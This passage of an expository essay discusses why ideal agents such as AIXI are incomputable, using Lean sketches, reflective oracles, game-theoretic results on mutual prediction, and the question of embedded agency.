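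One could maximize over programs instead, but there may be no best program. If an environment gives a reward of $1 - 1/(n+1)$ to the program with number $n$, each program does worse than the next, as in the earlier example where the agent names a whole number.

Another way around the type mismatch is to give the environment the policy itself:

```lean
def guessEnv (p : Policy) (h : History) (a : Machine) : Light :=
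  if bit (p h) = bit a then .red else .green
```

Lean accepts `guessEnv (agent v hv)`, but `guessEnv p` is computable only if `p` is, since you can find `p h` by checking whether pulling A after `h` gives a red light. So if the agent is incomputable, an environment that predicts it perfectly is incomputable too.

The agent should also be a best policy in the environment that contains it, and here no policy is:

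```lean
theorem no_best_in_own_env : ¬∃ p : Policy, ∀ q,
    envValue (guessEnv p) q ≤ envValue (guessEnv p) p
```

A policy `p` gets a red light at every step of `guessEnv p`, for a total of $-5$. The policy that always pulls the other machine gets 0. `Classical.choose` can't supply an agent here, because there is no existence proof to give it.

### Two agents that predict each other

The same difficulty arises when two agents reason about each other. Suppose two programs play Matching Pennies, and each runs the other to predict its move. The first program runs the second, which runs the first, and so on, so neither ever moves. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) compare this to a scene in *The Princess Bride* in which a man tries to work out which of two cups is poisoned by reasoning about what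 his opponent expects him to think.

The agents could form beliefs about each other instead of running each other. Suppose each spreads its belief over all computable strategies and plays a best reply. Nachbar showed that no computable strategy is a best reply to that belief in Matching Pennies. Each agent therefore plays an incomputable strategy, to which the other had assigned probability zero.

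If strategies can consult a halting oracle, the same argument shows that a best reply to a belief over all of those strategies needs a stronger oracle, and this continues for every ordinary oracle. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) describes the same pattern for prediction. The standard mixture of all the hypotheses that programs with an oracle $A$ can approximate from below gives an ideal predictor, but its predictions are not computable from $A$. They are computable from the halting problem for programs with access to $A$, but using that as the oracle enlarges the set of hypotheses, and the new oracle cannot compute the ideal predictor for the larger set.

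In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer gave a condition under which players who start with different beliefs learn to predict each other. Each player's belief must contain a *grain of truth*, which roughly means that it gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. The problem is to find a set of strategies that contains the best replies to beliefs over that set.

A small set of computable strategies can contain a best reply to every belief about which of its members the opponent uses. Wyeth and colleagues explain that the strategies $g_t$ form such a set in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where $g_t$ cooperates until round $t$ or until either player defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. The difficulty begins when the set must include every computable strategy.

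### How incomputable AIXI is

AIXI gives some probability to every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. Leike and Hutter prove by contradiction that AIXI is not computable. If it were, an environment could simulate it, and they build one that gives reward 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and reward 1 forever after the first deviation.

If AIXI were computable, there would also be a computable environment that gives a reward of 0 while the agent acts as AIXI would, and 1 forever once it deviates. AIXI would give this environment some prior probability, say 0.001. There, AIXI would get only zeros and learn to expect them, so at some point its estimate of its own future value, on a scale where 1 is the highest possible, would fall below 0.001. But everything it has seen is consistent with this environment, so it must value a deviation at 0.001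 or more. AIXI picks the action with the highest value, so its estimate can't be below 0.001, which is a contradiction.

Leike and Hutter then measure how far AIXI is from being computable with the *arithmetical hierarchy*. Its level $\Delta^0_1$ contains what ordinary programs can compute, and $\Delta^0_2$ what programs with a halting oracle can compute. Each further level adds an oracle for the halting problem of the programs one level below. The table gives the levels that are sufficient:

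| agent | exactly optimal | $\varepsilon$-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| known environment that never ends | $\Delta^0_2$ | $\Delta^0_1$ |
| AIXI with a finite lifetime | $\Delta^0_3$ | $\Delta^0_2$ |
| AIXI with discounting, original definition | $\Delta^0_4$ | $\Delta^0_3$ |
| AIXI with discounting, revised definition | $\Delta^0_3$ | $\Delta^0_2$ |

The penalty game belongs in the first row, which also requires a computable discount function. For a finite lifetime, the levels apply to finding a policy with the lifetime as an input, because the policy for any one lifetime is a finite table.

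Exact optimality is one level higher than $\varepsilon$-optimality because it requires finding out whether two actions tie. The original definition of AIXI adds another level because it counts rewards only from histories that never end. That restriction can also lead to bad choices. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the environment, while another gives 0.01 and lets the environment continue without further rewards. Under the original definition the first action has value 0, so AIXI takes the second. Leike and Hutter's revised definition counts every reward the agent receives, which corrects the choice and removes the extra level.

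The functions at level $\Delta^0_2$ are *limit computable*. A program can compute such a function by repeatedly revising its answer, which eventually settles on the right one or, if the answer is a real number, converges to it. The program need not ever indicate how accurate its current answer is.

Settling for near-optimality makes a policy computable in the first row of the table, but not always for AIXI. AIXI's prior probabilities depend on a choice of universal Turing machine, and Leike and Hutter construct a machine for which every policy within 1/9 of optimal solves the halting problem. At certain points the agent can take a sure reward of 1/2 per step, or try for a reward of 1 that continues only if a particular program halts. The better action is worth at least 1/8 more, so a policy within 1/9 of optimal must choose it.

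### Reflective oracles

A *reflective oracle* answers questions about randomized programs that may consult the same oracle. Each question is whether a given program, on a given input, returns 1 with probability greater than a given fraction $p$. If the program always halts with 0 or 1, the oracle answers yes when the probability is greater than $p$, answers no when it is smaller, and may answer at random when it is exactly $p$. If the program sometimes runs forever, the oracle assigns the probability of that happening to the outputs 0 and 1 in some fixed way and answers accordingly.

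The oracle's random answers prevent the usual diagonal contradiction. Consider a program that queries the oracle on whether the program itself will return 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers with a fair coin toss, the program returns 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which is a case where the oracle is allowed to toss a coin.

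A program with this oracle can also choose between two actions without detecting ties. Suppose the actions have values $x$ and $y$ between 0 and 1. Wyeth and colleagues construct a program that returns 1 with probability $(x - y + 1)/2$, and ask the oracle whether that probability exceeds 1/2. For values of 0.7 and 0.4 the probability is 0.65, so the answer is yes and the agent takes the first action. If the values tie, either answer leads to a best action.

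In the penalty game, this gives an exactly optimal policy if policies may be random. If the program to be avoided returns 0 or 1, the oracle's answer gives the safe bit. If the program never halts, both bits are safe, so a random choice is still optimal.

Two agents can now play best replies to each other without simulating each other endlessly. By Kleene's recursion theorem, each program can use its own source code and the other's. It queries the oracle about the other program's behaviour instead of running it, then picks a best action. Wyeth and colleagues prove that every step of this procedure ends and that the resulting strategies are a Nash equilibrium. In a single round of Matching Pennies, both agents must choose heads or tails with equal probability, because otherwise one of them would have a better reply.

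The set of strategies that programs with a fixed reflective oracle can play also satisfies Kalai and Lehrer's condition. It includes all computable strategies, a mixture that gives weight to every strategy in the set, and a best reply to that mixture. Nachbar had proved such a result impossible under certain assumptions. One is roughly that, for every random strategy, the set contains a deterministic one that takes only actions the random strategy is reasonably likely to take. This assumption fails here because the oracle's answers are random.

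Reflective oracles also remove the type mismatch, because an agent with such an oracle has a program text. An environment can take this text as input and query the same oracle about what the agent will do. Formalizing this in Lean would require a new type of program, since Mathlib's `RecursiveIn` covers only deterministic oracles.

The first existence proof for reflective oracles used a fixed-point theorem and gave no method for finding one. Later work showed that some reflective oracles are limit computable, and Wyeth and colleagues extend that work. For certain finite sets of queries, *Reflective Oracles* (2015) gives a more direct construction that turns each query into a player in a game. One move earns the player the probability that the program returns 1, and the other earns $p$. In a Nash equilibrium, the player makes the first move if the probability is greater than $p$ and the second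 if it is smaller, so any method for finding equilibria also finds the oracle's answers.

Different reflective oracles break ties differently. Wyeth and colleagues point out that every probability distribution over infinite sequences is computable with *some* reflective oracle. Their results require all players to share one oracle. They find this assumption hard to justify for players in the real world, but more plausible for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

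### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI predicts its observations but not its own actions. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study a variant called *joint AIXI*, which uses a single universal belief to predict both. They find that it can fail to learn even an environment that copies each action into the next observation. For some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the correct observations so far tends to 0. These sequences are incomputable, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose one of them.

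Kusum shows that prediction with a reflective oracle avoids this failure. For example, every second bit of a sequence might copy the one before it, while the other bits follow no computable pattern. A rival predictor could predict the copied bits with certainty and use the reflective predictor's forecasts for the rest. The rival is computable from those forecasts, so it is among the hypotheses that the reflective predictor mixes. This limits how much worse the reflective predictor can do in total than the rival. If the limit is 20 bits, the reflective predictor can give a copied bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most 20 times.

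*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles for agents that form beliefs about whole universes that contain them. The agents assign higher prior probability to simpler universes. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so each agent starts out expecting others to resemble it and treats its own actions as evidence about theirs.

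This changes what the agent does in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. With the same payoffs as before, an agent that takes the copy's move as fixed will defect, because defecting earns more whichever move the copy makes. An agent that treats its own move as evidence about the copy's compares 3 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and cooperates. Philosophers dispute which choice is rational, because the agent's choice doesn't cause the copy's.

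In Lean, the utility function can express either view. Every best policy defects throughout the game if `v p` is what `p` earns against a fixed opponent that ignores `p`'s moves, and cooperates throughout if `v p` is what `p` earns against a copy of itself. Lean accepts the definition of `agent` in both cases, so the user must decide beforehand how the agent's choice is related to its opponent's. Meulemans and colleagues instead let the agent learn how similar it is to its opponent.

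### What an incomputable ideal is for

Some philosophers don't expect a theory of rational choice to provide a method of choosing. Lopez-Wild, in *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, quotes James Joyce's view that expected-utility theory describes what makes a choice right and is not a guide to deliberation. On this view, it doesn't matter that no program can follow the best policy, because the policy is a standard for judging how far a program falls short.

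Applying the standard requires the best attainable value, but not a policy that attains it. In the penalty game the best value is 0, so a program's value directly gives its loss. In other problems with computable environments and discounted sums, a program can calculate this loss to any accuracy. For AIXI, the best value under the revised definition is limit computable, but for some universal machines it is not computable. In those cases, one can approximate a program's loss but never know how accurate the approximation is. Leike and Hutter accept an ideal agent that is only limit computable. They hold that an agent that is not even limit computable would be useless as a guide for practical research.

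Lopez-Wild argues for taking computability into account from the start because humans, animals and algorithms are most likely computable. He doesn't claim that rationality demands it. His theorem shows that an agent's preferences have a computable utility function if they satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and one further condition. The condition concerns simple gambles, which have finitely many outcomes from a fixed list and rational probabilities. For each simple gamble, a program must be able to list everything the agent ranks strictly above it and everything the agent ranks strictly below it.

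As with the chess player's draw, the proof finds an option's utility by comparing the option with mixtures of two fixed gambles. A program makes these comparisons by waiting for the option to appear on a list of options better or worse than a mixture. Appearing on a "better" list gives a lower bound on the option's utility, and appearing on a "worse" list gives an upper bound. An option that ties with a mixture never appears on that mixture's lists, but other mixtures still provide bounds.

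An agent can satisfy this condition and still have no computable best option. Lopez-Wild also proves, as a partial converse, that a computable utility function on a suitably compact set of outcomes always gives preferences of the required kind. The sequences of bits in the penalty game form such a set, and their total reward is computable. An agent that ranks gambles over these sequences by expected reward therefore meets all of Lopez-Wild's conditions, but no program can output a sequence that the agent ranks highest. Computable preferences let a program confirm that one option is better than another, but they do not always let it find the best of infinitely many.

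The *embedded agency* objection is about where the agent is, and would apply even if the best policy were easy to compute. Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who acts on the game from outside and can't be changed by anything in it. A real agent's computations happen inside the world it is trying to predict. AIXI is also harder to compute than any environment it considers, so none of them could contain it.

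Wyeth and Hutter consider AIXI with a reflective oracle an excellent response, because the agent and its environments are then equally hard to compute. The main limitation they see is that this agent still has unlimited time to compute, so it is unclear how it would treat a chance to improve its own program, which is valuable mainly to an agent with limited computing power. They also discuss a proposal by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring in which the agent is only some bits on the tape of the machine that runs the environment. No part of the agent is then outside its world, but the proposal assumes so little that Wyeth and Hutter doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence.
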